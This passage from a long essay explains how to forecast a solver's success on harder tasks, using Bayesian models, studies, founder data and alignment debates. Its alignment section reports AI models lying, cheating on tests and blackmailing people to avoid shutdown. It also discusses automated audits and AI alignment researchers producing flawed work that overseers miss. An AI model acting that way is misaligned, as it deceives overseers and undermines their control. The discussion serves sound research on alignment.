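A good record on one task can fail to carry over to another, even when the two seem closely related. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that specialised AI forecasters now equal or beat the best people on ordinary forecasting questions, such as who will win an election. When the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI forecasters about a year earlier, they did significantly worse on questions about how one event would change the chance of another, such as how an election result would affect the chance of a stock market crash. This was apparently because they didn't fully understand these conditional questions.

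Two other studies measured more directly how well results carry over between difficulty levels and between groups of people. The running example requires predicting a fixed solver's success rate on harder tasks from its results on easier ones, and neither study tested a way to do that.

Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, studied whether training an AI model on tasks of one difficulty helps it with tasks of another. They ranked the questions in six benchmarks by difficulty, fitting the one-parameter model to the results of thousands of language models, and divided each benchmark into ten equal groups from easiest to hardest. For each of seven language models, they trained a separate copy on each group and tested it on the other nine.

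Training on questions of one difficulty helped most on groups of similar difficulty. The benefit shrank as the gap widened, and some models did worse than before training. On MMLU-Pro, a set of exam questions from many subjects, a model trained on the easiest group improved on nearby groups, but its results quickly got worse in the harder half. Training on the hardest group didn't reliably help with easy questions either. On school mathematics, Qwen models improved across a fairly wide range of difficulty, but Llama models mostly didn't. On a set of science questions, training had almost no benefit, whatever the gap in difficulty.

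Training changes the model, so these results don't show how an unchanged model's success rate falls with difficulty. A model's results on easy questions could accurately predict its results on hard ones even if training on the easy questions didn't help it with the hard ones. One of Kordi and colleagues' preliminary checks is more relevant to forecasting. They tested newer models that they hadn't used to rank the questions, and those models also did steadily worse from the easiest group to the hardest, so the ranking held for new models. But the groups covered only questions that earlier models had already attempted, so the check doesn't show how to rank a problem that nobody has tried.

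In *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) gave language models the success rate on a question for one subgroup of test-takers, such as men or younger people. The models also received descriptions of the subgroup and the full sample, and had to predict the full sample's success rate on the same question.

This worked well on ICAR, a fairly uniform test of verbal reasoning and number and letter series. The predictions were off by an average of 3 to 4 percentage points, and their correlation with the real success rates was above 0.92. On TIMSS, which tests school mathematics and science in many countries, the average error was 12 to 16 points and the correlation was only about 0.5 to 0.7. Romero and colleagues attribute the weaker results to TIMSS's more varied questions and to differences between countries.

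A simpler method is to assume that the full sample does as well as the subgroup. On ICAR, this gave an average error of about 7 points, which was larger than the language models' error. But on TIMSS, the subgroups' success rates correlated with the full sample's at about 0.83, higher than any of the models' predictions did. Romero and colleagues averaged the two sets of figures in different ways, so the comparison is rough, but the models' adjustments seem to have made the ranking of TIMSS questions less accurate.

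Each subgroup was also part of the sample whose results the models had to predict, which made the task easier than predicting the results of a separate group. Romero and colleagues then used the same method to estimate how well the world's population would do on each question. Nobody has tested a representative sample of humanity on these questions, so those estimates can't be checked against actual results.

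## The argument from past "impossible" successes

When sceptics have been wrong about what a solver could do, people may infer that they are also wrong about a much harder problem. Yudkowsky made an argument of this kind in the 2013 LessWrong thread, after a reader asked why MIRI thought it had a medium chance of reaching its goal of building an AI that was more capable than people and would reliably act in their interests.

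### The 2013 exchange

Yudkowsky replied that he didn't know how to estimate such a chance, because people sometimes do things that looked impossible beforehand. He counted three to five lesser "impossibilities" among his own achievements. One was writing a hugely popular Harry Potter fan fiction and using it to recruit medallists from the International Mathematical Olympiad. He admitted that these were much easier than the AI problem. But he argued that the rules people used to dismiss MIRI's chances would also have led them to dismiss these achievements, as well as Google and Apple, in advance.

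Shulman objected that Yudkowsky had picked Google and Apple after they succeeded, and that Yudkowsky's own record also included failures, such as a project called Flare, commercial software and an early plan to build AI before nanotechnology wars in 2015. Even the fan fiction was one of several things Yudkowsky had tried, and Shulman said most of the others had wasted time and money. Shulman also didn't think statistics would have ruled out Apple. He estimated that data on founders, combined with the judgment of leading investors, would have given it a medium chance of doing well and perhaps a 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 chance of enormous success.

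Yudkowsky then asked what he would have to achieve next for Shulman to admit that his own approach made bad predictions. The question was fair, because someone who calls a thing nearly impossible should be able to say what would change their mind. Shulman suggested two advances in AI as important as Judea Pearl's causal networks, a mathematical way to represent cause and effect. Yudkowsky answered that MIRI shouldn't publish work that powerful, and asked why one such advance wouldn't be enough. Shulman also proposed that independent AI experts judge the output of MIRI's workshops, if possible without knowing whose it was. Yudkowsky rejected this too, because he thought academics often dismiss correct ideas.

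They also disagreed about what a surprising success would prove. Shulman would have raised his estimate of Yudkowsky's ability, but he saw no reason to give up statistics. He also thought even a team as productive as Einstein or the mathematician John von Neumann wouldn't have a high chance of reaching the target, because it was so hard.

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who joined the thread, took a similar position. He thought an "impossible" success should raise expectations for tasks of about the same difficulty in related fields. It should also raise the estimated chance of solving much harder problems, or problems that need very different skills, but that chance should stay low.

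None of this settled whether MIRI should try. Shulman agreed that a 10% chance of saving the world would be far more than enough reason to act, but he doubted that the evidence supported a figure that high.

### A model with three levels of ability

The one-parameter model, in which the chance of success depends on ability minus difficulty, lets us check these positions with numbers. Suppose each person has one of three ability levels, "impossible" feats like the fan fiction have a difficulty of 3, and the target has a difficulty of 10.

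| Ability | Share of people | Chance at difficulty 3 | Chance at difficulty 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 4.7% | 0.005% |
| 3 | 9.9% | 50% | 0.09% |
| 8 | 0.1% | 99.3% | 12% |

Before someone has tried anything, their chance of success is the average over the three levels, weighted by each level's share. That gives 9% at difficulty 3 and 0.025% at difficulty 10.

Suppose this person attempts five tasks of difficulty 3, wins three and loses two. A given sequence of three wins and two losses has a probability of about 0.01% for someone with an ability of 0, 3.1% for an ability of 3 and 0.004% for an ability of 8. Multiplying these by the shares and dividing by the total gives a 97% chance that the person's ability is 3. The forecast for another task of difficulty 3 rises from 9% to 49%, and the forecast for the target from 0.025% to 0.09%. The chance on the target has more than tripled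 but is still below one in a thousand, which illustrates Wei Dai's conclusion.

The two losses lower the forecast for the target much more than the forecast for similar tasks. If the person had won all five, the forecast for another similar task would be 62% instead of 49%, while the forecast for the target would be 2.9%, about 33 times as high as it is with the losses. Someone with an ability of 8 loses only about one in 150 tasks of difficulty 3, so two losses in five attempts almost rule out that ability. Shulman was right to insist on counting the failures.

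But the difficulty of the failures matters too. If the two losses had come at difficulty 10, the forecast for the target would be 0.8%, because even someone with an ability of 8 usually fails at that level. Some of Yudkowsky's failures, such as the plan to build AI, were far more ambitious than a fan fiction, so a forecaster who treats all his failures as equally difficult is unfair to him.

### Which conclusions depend on the prior

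Nobody knows what share of people have an ability of 8. The table repeats the forecasts for three possible shares, adjusting the share of people with an ability of 3 to keep the total at 100%.

| Share with ability 8 | Similar task after 3 wins, 2 losses | Target after 3 wins, 2 losses | Similar task after 5 wins | Target after 5 wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 49% | 0.09% | 51% | 0.4% |
| 0.1% | 49% | 0.09% | 62% | 2.9% |
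| 1% | 49% | 0.09% | 88% | 9.3% |

For the mixed record, the prior share makes no visible difference. After five straight wins, the forecast for the target varies by a factor of about 20 depending on that share, so two people could agree on every fact about a perfect record and still disagree about the target. Each further win at the same difficulty would help less. The forecast can never exceed 12%, the chance of success for someone with an ability of 8. A forecaster who thinks even higher abilities exist would have a higher limit, but easy wins can't identify those people, because someone with an ability of 8 already wins 99.3% of tasks at difficulty 3, compared with 99.99% for someone with an ability of 12.

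Yudkowsky asked what should change a sceptic's mind, and the model suggests that repeated unlikely successes should. Suppose that after three wins and two losses, the person succeeds at a task of difficulty 7, which the forecaster gave a 1.8% chance. The forecast for the target rises only from 0.09% to 0.10%, because a lucky person with an ability of 3 is still by far the likelier explanation. A second success at difficulty 7 raises it to 0.4% and a third to 5.9%. A person with an ability of 3 would have to get lucky each time, with a chance of about 1 in 55, whereas high ability would explain all three successes at once. Shulman made the same point in the thread when he wrote that explanations based on chance, unlike those based on hidden ability, suffer "exponential penalties". He added that a forecaster who keeps having to make large updates should start to distrust the model, which concedes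 part of what Yudkowsky wanted.

After five straight wins, a single success at difficulty 7 would raise the forecast for the target from 2.9% to 11%. So whether one breakthrough should persuade a sceptic depends on the rest of the record.

All of these figures come from a model in which one ability applies to every task. Wei Dai thought that extraordinary verbal ability explained much, if not all, of Yudkowsky's success, and Shulman considered him stronger verbally than mathematically. If they were right, the fan fiction was weaker evidence about research in mathematics and AI than it is in the model.

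### Meeting people because they succeeded

Yudkowsky argued that if the sceptics' approach were right, nobody you know personally should do anything "impossible" after you meet them. The only people who did such things should be strangers whom the media picked out afterwards, or people you met because they had already succeeded. His counterexample was Tomer Kagan, founder of the search company Quixey. Yudkowsky had expected Quixey to fail because the idea wasn't good enough, but his colleague Michael Vassar had said that Kagan would succeed at anything he tried. Shulman replied that he had heard Vassar say such things about a number of people and projects, most of which hadn't done as well. Yudkowsky considered the matter settled in Vassar's favour because Quixey had already got further than he had thought possible, but the company closed in 2017.

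Shulman also cited his own college fraternity, several of whose members had become billionaires, including Mark Zuckerberg. He said that before Facebook, he considered Zuckerberg the most promising entrepreneur he knew, with an expected future wealth in the hundreds of millions of dollars. A forecaster who uses detailed evidence about an acquaintance can therefore expect that person to be exceptionally successful without abandoning base rates.

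Wei Dai pointed out that he had first noticed Yudkowsky because of an impressive early essay, and that almost everyone who meets Yudkowsky now has heard of him because of his successes. Yudkowsky replied that this raised an interesting philosophical question, because however many impossible things he did, the next person he met could attribute them all to selection, since they had heard of him because of those successes.

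He had a point, because the successes that made someone known are still evidence. Suppose 100,000 people with the abilities in the model each attempt three tasks of difficulty 3, and a forecaster hears only about those who win all three. About 1,345 people will do so, and 98 of them, or 7%, will have an ability of 8. The forecaster gets the same 7% by starting from the share of each ability in the whole population and updating on three wins, so the estimate needs no further reduction for fame.

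Counting the wins twice is a mistake. A forecaster who starts from the 7% of people they have heard of who have an ability of 8, then updates again on the same three wins, will put the chance that a person has that ability at 38%. The calculation also fails if the person had losses that the forecaster never heard about.

### Repeat founders

Shulman cited data on founders to say that successful ones often fail on a second try, though their odds are somewhat better than others'. Lerner (2010), in *Performance Persistence in Entrepreneurship and Venture Capital*, gives figures from a study he wrote with Paul Gompers, Anna Kovner and David Scharfstein. Founders backed by venture capital who had already taken a company public had a 30% chance of doing so with their next one, compared with 18% for first-time founders and 20% for founders who had previously failed. According to strategy+business,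 the study covered several thousand companies from 1986 to 2003 and also counted those that had filed to go public.

A past success therefore roughly doubles a founder's odds of succeeding, whereas one win in the three-level model raises the odds about fourfold. Even so, 70% of the successful founders fail the next time.

The 20% success rate for founders who had failed is harder to explain. If each founder's chance of success never changed, a beta-binomial model that gives 18% for new founders and 30% after one success would give about 15% after one failure. The actual rate may be higher because founders learn from failure, or because investors give a second chance only to the more promising ones.

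A past success can also help cause the next one. Gompers, Kovner and colleagues (2010) found in *Performance persistence in entrepreneurship* that successful founders were persistently good at choosing the right industry and time to start a company. They suggest that suppliers and customers who believe in a founder's timing are more willing to commit resources to the new company. A mathematician's reputation may similarly bring her better collaborators, but it doesn't affect whether a conjecture is true.

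The pattern may not hold for founders without venture capital. *A Market for Lemons* (2017) reports that later research with more representative samples of serial founders found evidence of both success after failure and failure after success.

Success meant going public for every company these founders started. The data therefore support the view that a successful founder is more likely to succeed again at a similar level of difficulty. They don't show how much a first success raises the chance of building something on the scale of Apple, and MIRI's goal required that kind of increase in difficulty.

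### Whether success with current AI carries over

People now make the same inference about alignment, the work of getting AI systems to act as their developers intend. Here the solver is the field of alignment research, the record is its results on current AI systems, and the target is aligning a system far more capable than any human.

Jan Leike, who works on alignment at Anthropic, made the optimistic case in *Alignment is not solved* in January 2026. In early 2025, he was so worried about models lying and cheating on tests that he wrote an internal memo. Simple interventions then worked better than he had feared. Newer models behaved much better in automated audits, in which one AI model tries to provoke another into misbehaving and a third judges the result. Leike also reports that one dangerous type of behaviour, which had included blackmailing people to avoid shutdown, fell to "essentially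 0" in Anthropic's models from September 2025. He stresses that nobody could have been sure of this outcome beforehand.

Leike doesn't claim that this record extends to superintelligence. He says researchers are still working "on easy mode", because they can read and understand what their models produce. He also reports that his team spent much of 2025 on hard tasks without clear right answers and made little progress. That work resembles the problem of superintelligence more closely than the successes do.

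His solution is a nearer target. Researchers only need to build an AI that they can trust and that matches them at alignment research. This AI can then work out how to align its successors.

Evan Hubinger, also at Anthropic, agrees that current models are mostly well aligned, but he concludes less from this in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (November 2025). He uses his colleague Chris Olah's scale of difficulty, which runs from trivial through the steam engine and the Apollo programme to P versus NP. He argues that researchers have so far had to fix only bad behaviour that they could easily detect. They would probably have managed that even if the whole problem were as hard as Apollo, so their success hardly counts against that possibility.

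The disagreement is about how likely the recent successes were if alignment is hard. Suppose a forecaster starts with equal chances that alignment is easy or hard, and thinks the successes had a 95% chance of occurring if it is easy. If they had an 80% chance of occurring if it is hard, the probability that alignment is easy rises only from 50% to 54%. If they had a 40% chance, it rises to 70%. Leike's nervousness in early 2025 is some evidence for the 40% figure, and Hubinger's argument supports the 80% figure.

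Hubinger does treat the record as evidence where it has tested a specific worry. In early 2024, he gave a 5% to 10% chance that training ever larger models to predict text would by itself cause catastrophic misalignment. He lowered this to between 1% and 5% after models grew larger without it happening. He had given a 20% to 25% chance that training AI systems to pursue goals in the world over long periods would cause it. This remains his greatest concern, because developers had done little such training by late 2025.

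Yudkowsky now argues against extrapolating from early successes. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he and Nate Soares argue that researchers can learn from their failures only until an AI could kill everyone, because a failure after that point would leave nobody to learn from it. Yudkowsky adds that gradual progress doesn't help, since methods developed before that point still have to work after it.

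This is consistent with his 2013 view that people solve "impossible" problems by staying engaged with them long enough to learn from surprises, since one fatal failure would end that process. The argument is good reason to treat the last step as untested, but Yudkowsky and Soares need further claims about how different a superintelligent AI would be to establish how likely today's methods are to fail there.

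Even an easy problem can go unsolved. *If AI alignment is only as hard as building the steam engine* points out that using AI to align AI is untried, and that people may be unable to tell whether it is working. A participant in the 2013 thread had similarly complained that MIRI's arguments showed that someone could do a thing, but not that MIRI would. Success also depends on effort, so a forecast for alignment has to specify how hard people will try. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* cites the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who thinks political will for international coordination and heavy investment in safety could cut the existential risk from misalignment to 7%.

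### Ten alignment failures out of ten

Even a perfect record, such as one from August 2026, leaves much room for dispute. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) describes AI agents, built from Claude Opus 4.8, that tried to correct ten types of misbehaviour in small language models, including deception, flattery and giving in to requests disguised to get around a model's safeguards. For each type, a team of five agents read the literature, proposed training methods and tried them out for up to two days, guided by scores on three to five public tests.

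The agents improved the models' behaviour on all ten. The improvements also appeared on a test the agents had never seen, and when Chen and colleagues applied the methods to models up to 4.7 times larger. But when the agents worked towards only one test, the results didn't generalise.

Under Laplace's rule, ten wins in ten attempts would imply a 92% chance of success on the eleventh. That forecast is reasonable if the eleventh is another well-studied failure with several good tests, though "success" would still mean reducing the failure rather than eliminating it. Anthropic reports that the methods closed 26% to 96% of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect score.

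The agents also beat 28 experienced safety researchers on all seven problems the researchers had proposed ideas for. But each researcher had at most eight hours and couldn't revise an idea after seeing results, while the agents' score was the best of roughly 150 methods. Chen and colleagues sensibly don't treat this as a direct comparison.

They also warn that their record may not extend to open-ended research that is hard to supervise, and that some failures are too new or too rare for anyone to have built a test. An earlier version by Chen, Wen and Kirchner had a broader title, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The new title drops "Reliably" and adds "Well-characterized", which describes the ten problems more accurately.

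One experiment came closer to the use Leike has in mind, where an AI aligns a more capable successor. Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, its best solution had closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the Opus 4.8 that Anthropic released. This is an impressive result for around 2,400 training examples, but the early version had already received some alignment training, and Sonnet 5 aimed for a high score on the same type of audit that measured its success. The two models were also only two points apart on an index of general capability (156 and 158), so the experiment is weak evidence about what would happen with a much more capable successor.

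Leike's plan would cover a large gap with many small steps, but the risks of the steps add up. If each generation of AI had an independent 95% chance of aligning the next, the chance that all ten of ten handovers succeed would be about 60%. *Product Alignment is not Superintelligence Alignment* likewise calls each new generation a roll of the dice unless people have guarantees that safety will carry over. The real odds could be better if researchers catch mistakes and repeat the step, as they can now.

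Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) that much alignment research depends on judgments that are hard to check. AI systems doing this research could produce convincing work with a serious error that neither people nor other AI systems notice. People would then wrongly believe that the next system was aligned, and they would record a failure as a success.

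Leike suggests having AI models replicate the most interesting results many times. That would catch random mistakes, but a reader pointed out in a comment under his post that closely related models are likely to share the same errors of judgment. Ten replications by copies of one model could then provide little more evidence than one. Chen and colleagues' agents had tests that showed when a method had failed, and a long run of wins with such tests is weak evidence about work that has none.

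## Stating the forecast and choosing the next test

We can put a ceiling on the 64-hour forecast without fitting a curve. If a solver never does better on harder tasks than on easier ones, its success rate at the hardest level it has tried is the most it can achieve on anything harder. In the running example, the solver completed 5 of 10 four-hour tasks, so the estimated ceiling is 50%, but ten tasks give only a rough estimate. For samples this small, *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) recommends Wilson's interval, a standard formula for proportions, or a Bayesian interval. Both run from about 24% to 76% here, slightly narrower than the exact interval of 19% to 81%.

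The ceiling applies to the average 64-hour task, so the chance of success on a particular one may be above it. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* points out that a task can be long because it has many repetitive subtasks or because it is intrinsically hard. Renaming thousands of files by hand might take a person 64 hours, but a solver that can write a short program would finish easily. The forecast below is for a project whose parts depend on one another and that has no such shortcut.

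### Averaging over the curves

Going below the ceiling requires a curve. The three curves fitted earlier give the solver a 0.0015% chance at 64 hours (constant hazard), 2.6% (Weibull with a shape of 0.6) and 5.9% (log-logistic with a slope of 1). A forecaster who thinks each is equally likely to be right should take the plain average:

(0.0015% + 2.6% + 5.9%)/3 = 2.8%

The log-logistic curve supplies about 70% of this figure and the Weibull curve nearly all the rest. The constant hazard adds almost nothing, but its weight matters because it takes probability away from the other two:

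| Constant hazard | Weibull | Log-logistic | Forecast at 64 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5% | 5% | 0.42% |
| 33% | 33% | 33% | 2.8% |
| 0% | 50% | 50% | 4.2% |
| 0% | 0% | 100% | 5.9% |

Even a forecaster who is 90% sure that the constant-hazard curve is right should give a probability nearly 280 times as high as the curve's. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) explain in *Probing the Improbable* that a calculation gives the probability of an event only if the argument behind it is sound, so a tiny answer is suspect when the argument has a much larger chance of being flawed. A geometric mean of the three forecasts would hide that chance of error, because one very small number makes the whole product small. It gives 0.28%, a tenth of the plain average.

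Forecasters can often ignore the choice of weights when they combine forecasts. *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of more than 50 years of research, reports that a simple average often beats more complicated weighting. *Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2023) adds that two sets of weights must be surprisingly different before the combined forecasts differ meaningfully. But in the running example, the individual forecasts differ by a factor of nearly four thousand, and there are no outcomes at 64 hours to compare them with.

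Toxicologists have a similar problem when they estimate low-dose risk from high-dose experiments. *State-of-the-Science Workshop Report* notes that alternative models can give strikingly different low-dose estimates, and that participants discussed averaging over models. Averaging makes the disagreement visible in the forecast but doesn't resolve it.

The twenty outcomes barely help in choosing the weights. Updating equal weights on them raises the forecast only from 2.8% to 2.9%. Other solvers' results are more useful. Hamilton found a Weibull shape below 1 for every AI system, so the constant hazard probably deserves much less than a third of the weight as a description of average success. Reducing its weight would move the forecast towards 4.2%. Equal weights are still a reasonable start if the forecaster can test them soon.

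More one-hour and four-hour tasks would locate the 50% horizon more precisely. That would help, since with equal weights the forecast is 1.1% if the true horizon is two hours and 6.8% if it is eight. But these tasks would do little to determine what the weights should be.

### What ten 16-hour tasks would show

At 16 hours, the constant hazard predicts a 6% success rate and the other two curves predict 20%. Suppose the solver attempts ten such tasks and completes two. The forecaster multiplies each curve's weight by the probability it gave to that result, which is proportional to p²(1 − p)⁸, where p is the curve's success rate at 16 hours. The constant hazard's weight falls from 33% to 15%, and the other two rise to about 43% each. Other results would change the forecast as follows:

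| Wins in ten 16-hour tasks | Forecast at 64 hours |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.2% |
| 1 | 2.6% |
| 2 | 3.6% |
| 5 | 4.2% |

The last row shows a weakness of averaging. Five wins would mean the solver did as well at 16 hours as at four, but the forecast would be only 4.2%, because an average can't exceed its highest component. With a 20% success rate, five or more wins in ten would happen only about 3% of the time, so after such a result the forecaster should doubt all three curves and fit new ones. For example, a log-logistic curve with a 16-hour horizon gives 20% at 64 hours.

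The test also lowers the upper bound on the success rate at 16 hours, even without a fitted curve. After no wins in ten, Wilson's interval for that rate runs from 0% to 28%. The usual normal approximation would give an interval from 0% to 0%, which wrongly implies that success is impossible.

The ten tasks should differ as much as possible. About 15% of METR's suite is public, and leaving out those tasks lowered Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon from 12 hours to about seven. A few machine-learning tasks on which the model did unusually well caused most of the drop. Ten 16-hour tasks of one kind could mislead a forecaster just as badly.

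### Telling the slower curves apart

The 16-hour test can't distinguish the Weibull curve from the log-logistic one. The curves cross between 17 and 18 hours, so their predicted success rates at 16 hours are almost the same, 20.3% and 20.0%. At 64 hours, the predictions differ by a factor of 2.3. The table shows roughly how many tasks of one length a tester would need to pick the right curve 90% of the time, whichever curve is right.

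| Task length | Weibull | Log-logistic | Tasks needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 88% | 94% | 130 |
| 16 hours | 20.3% | 20.0% | 90,000 |
| 32 hours | 8.9% | 11.1% | 1,300 |
| 64 hours | 2.6% | 5.9% | 240 |
| 128 hours | 0.4% | 3.0% | 130 |

Tasks much longer than 128 hours add little, since even the log-logistic curve predicts very few successes on them. Timing one person on each of 130 such tasks would also take over 16,000 hours. The 15-minute tasks would take about 33 hours, but they are in the range where Nguyen and Fithian found that difficulty hardly changes with human time. Extra failures there might come from that weak relationship or from occasional careless mistakes, in which case they wouldn't help predict performance on 64-hour projects.

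These numbers are also optimistic because they treat both curves as fixed. A Weibull curve with a shape of 0.82 fits the record perfectly and predicts 12% at 16 hours instead of 20%. *T-optimal designs for discrimination between two polynomial models* (2012) credits Atkinson and Fedorov with a criterion for this situation. The tester holds one model fixed and chooses the tests that make the other model's best fit as poor as possible. *T-optimal designs for multi-factor polynomial regression models via a semidefinite relaxation method* (2018) mentions a version for win-or-lose outcomes. In the running example, this criterion favours spreading the tasks over several lengths, so that no single shape lets the Weibull curve match the fixed model at all of them.

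In a related experiment, *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) predicted AI agents' scores after 12 hours of work from their scores after two and four hours. Two different curves had median errors of 10.7% and 10.9%, so a threefold extrapolation was again too short to favour either one. The hours in this experiment measure time spent working, not task difficulty.

Few decisions depend on whether the chance is 2.6% or 5.9%, so most forecasters don't need to settle which is right. The 16-hour test is more useful because it can show whether success falls as fast as the constant hazard predicts.

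Repeated runs are useful for a different question, what happens within a single task. A mixture of tasks with constant hazards can produce the log-logistic curve, and *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that a mixture of tasks with rising hazards can too, if the tasks differ enough in difficulty. In Zhao's model, if each task has a constant hazard, the chance that two runs of the same task both succeed equals the chance that one run succeeds on a task twice as long. For the solver's four-hour tasks, that chance is 4/(4 + 8), or 33%. If each task's hazard instead grows in proportion to the time worked, the chance that both runs succeed is 41%.

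In METR's data, Zhao found no AI system whose hazard clearly fell as a task went on. For the five leading systems in an older release of the data, the results pointed towards a hazard that doesn't fall. The newer release supported this less strongly, and that support disappeared when Zhao used only tasks that people had been timed on. The analysis also assumes that a four-hour task behaves like the first four hours of a longer one. No one can check this with METR's data, which never include the same task at two lengths. Zhao therefore recommends running the same task at several lengths. A tester could cut off a 64-hour project after 4 and 16 hours, set a goal for each stage, and run each version several times.

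None of this changes the forecast for a 64-hour task the forecaster hasn't read, because that forecast depends only on average success across tasks. It does undermine the idea that the solver becomes more reliable as it works, which someone might use to justify optimism about a particular long project.

### Evidence from outside the record

A forecaster who has read the target may see that it splits into steps the solver has already mastered. Google DeepMind researchers used a similar split in 2024 to test whether AI systems could carry out dangerous tasks. They divided each task into milestones and ran the system ten times from a prepared starting point at each one. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) describes a task with four milestones on which two Gemini models failed every run. The researchers calculated an upper limit of less than 1 in 2,700 on the chance of completing the whole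 task. Ten failed attempts at the whole task could not support a limit nearly that low. But the calculation assumes that each prepared starting point resembles the position a system would reach on its own. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* also cites evidence that such estimates can be lower than the true success rate.

The same method gives wildly different answers for the 64-hour target, depending on what happens after a failed step. Suppose the project consists of sixteen four-hour steps:

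- With one attempt per step and an independent 50% chance on each, the solver finishes 0.0015% of the time.
- If it can check each step and try up to five times, with a 50% chance on every try, it gets through a step 97% of the time and finishes the project 60% of the time.
- If the steps differ in difficulty as much as in the earlier example, where two attempts at the same task had a correlation of 0.6, five tries get it through a step only 70% of the time. It then finishes about 0.4% of the time.

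Being able to do all the parts of a problem supports a high forecast only if the solver can also recognise a failed step and usually succeeds on a later try. Repeating the four-hour tasks would test this directly.

The target may instead need something the solver has never done, such as inventing a method. This should lower the forecast, but only to the extent that the target is unusual for its length, because the curves already average over tasks that need new ideas. Suppose half of all 64-hour tasks need a new idea, and those tasks produce a tenth of the successes. The 2.8% average then becomes 0.6% for a task that needs a new idea and 5.1% for one that doesn't.

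### Erdil's case for starting from difficulty

A more radical response is to set the record aside and estimate the target's difficulty directly. Ege Erdil (2025), in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, argues for forecasting AI this way. Instead of extrapolating from what AI systems can do now, he suggests reasoning from first principles, from considerations such as the computing power of the human brain and the training data available for a task. He accepts that extrapolation is often more reliable for tasks that AI systems already do with minimal competence, but he thinks first principles work much better for tasks they can't do at all or do very poorly.

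His main evidence is a series of failed extrapolations. In 2013, the researchers Frey and Osborne expected computers to do well where programmers could specify a procedure for every contingency. Deep learning made such procedures unnecessary for many tasks. Later, people described AI as a prediction technology, just before systems began to write text and generate images. A 2016 table of what AI could do omitted the abilities that seemed most important by 2025, such as programming and mathematics.

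Erdil thinks the economist Daron Acemoglu repeated the mistake in 2024. Acemoglu multiplied the share of work exposed to language models (20%) by the share worth automating (23%), and combined the result with modest cost savings. He estimated that AI would raise economic output by about 0.7% in ten years. Erdil considers that estimate reasonable for a slightly better language model, but not for systems that learn to do entirely new kinds of work.

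Erdil's own estimate uses the log-uniform model from the study of problems of unknown difficulty. The human brain is proof that an algorithm with human abilities exists, and evolution found it with at most about 10⁴⁵ computing operations. Erdil estimates that people have used between 10²⁶ and 10³⁰ operations so far, and expects the total to grow a thousandfold by 2030. Starting from 10³⁰, that growth would cover three of the 15 factors of ten left before 10⁴⁵, which gives a 20% chance of finding a good enough algorithm by 2030. He halves this to 10% to allow for errors in the model, then argues that the real chance is significantly higher because AI developers can make up for a worse algorithm with more computing power.

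The failed extrapolations are good evidence that people misjudge which tasks AI will learn next. They are weaker evidence against a success curve, because Frey and Osborne judged which kinds of work suited computers and didn't measure how success fell as tasks got harder. They also don't show that reasoning from first principles would have done better. Erdil's best-known example of that method is Ray Kurzweil's 1999 forecast of human-level AI in 2029, which nobody can score yet.

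The 20% also depends heavily on the limits of the range. If the search began at 10²⁶ operations, the chance would be 16%, and if 10³⁶ operations were certain to be enough for an algorithm, it would be 50%. The choice of upper limit therefore matters as much here as the choice of curve does in the running example.

In 2020, Ajeya Cotra made a forecast of this kind by comparing the computing power that human-level AI might need with the amount developers would have, and arrived at a date in the 2050s. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* concludes that most of her assumptions held up but that her date now looks about twenty years too late. Her largest error was in how fast algorithms improve, which she put at about 30% a year when the real figure was closer to 200%. She had said she studied this part least. With corrected growth rates, a later version of the model gives 2030.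 This supports Erdil's view that the structure of such models can be sound, but it also shows that one uncertain number can change the result greatly, so a forecaster should try a range of values for every important input.

*Contra Alexander's Half Defence of Bio Anchors* accepts that rough estimates work when each step is off by a factor of about two, because the errors partly cancel. But it argues that averaging several estimates helps only if the process that produced them is sound. The post treats one of Cotra's estimates as a sign that her process was unsound, because it used the computation in all animal brains throughout evolution, most of it in nematode worms. The same objection applies to the 2.8% average, since the right curve may not be among the three.

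Knowing more about the mechanism doesn't necessarily solve the problem either. Toxicologists have built detailed models of how chemicals cause disease, hoping to estimate risks at doses too low to test. *What Role for Biologically Based Dose–Response Models in Estimating Low-Dose Risk?* argues that these models have the same difficulties as simple fitted curves, and that their complexity makes those difficulties worse.

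Erdil is forecasting what future AI systems will do, while the running example is about one existing solver. For that solver, extrapolating from four-hour tasks is still the better starting point, but first principles can help spot a constraint that didn't come up in the record. If the 64-hour project involves more code and notes than the solver can keep track of, and no four-hour task came close to that limit, the solver's success rate could fall faster than any of the three curves predicts.

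### Reporting the forecast

A bare "3%" would hide most of what a reader needs. A fuller report of the running example might read:

> The solver has about a 3% chance of completing the 64-hour project in one attempt, with its current tools and a fixed budget. This is the equally weighted average of three curves, which give 0.0015%, 2.6% and 5.9%. Other reasonable assumptions give 0.4% to 7%. Winning two of ten 16-hour tasks would raise the forecast to 3.6%, and winning none would lower it to 1.2%.

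The range of 0.4% to 7% shows how the forecast changes with the assumptions, and isn't a 95% interval. The lower end puts 90% of the weight on the constant hazard, and the upper end uses an eight-hour horizon with equal weights. Stating these assumptions lets readers substitute their own. The forecaster should also write down what counts as success before the attempt begins, since a dispute over partial credit could matter more than the choice of curve.

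### Scoring a forecast of a single event

Once the attempt is over, the forecaster can score the forecast. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, counting success as 1 and failure as 0. The log score is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster assigned to what happened. Lower is better for both. Both are proper scoring rules, which means forecasters get the best score on average by reporting the probability they believe.

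| Forecast | Brier if the solver fails | Brier if it succeeds | Log if it fails | Log if it succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0015% | under 0.0001 | 1.00 | under 0.0001 | 11.1 |
| 2.8% | 0.0008 | 0.94 | 0.029 | 3.6 |
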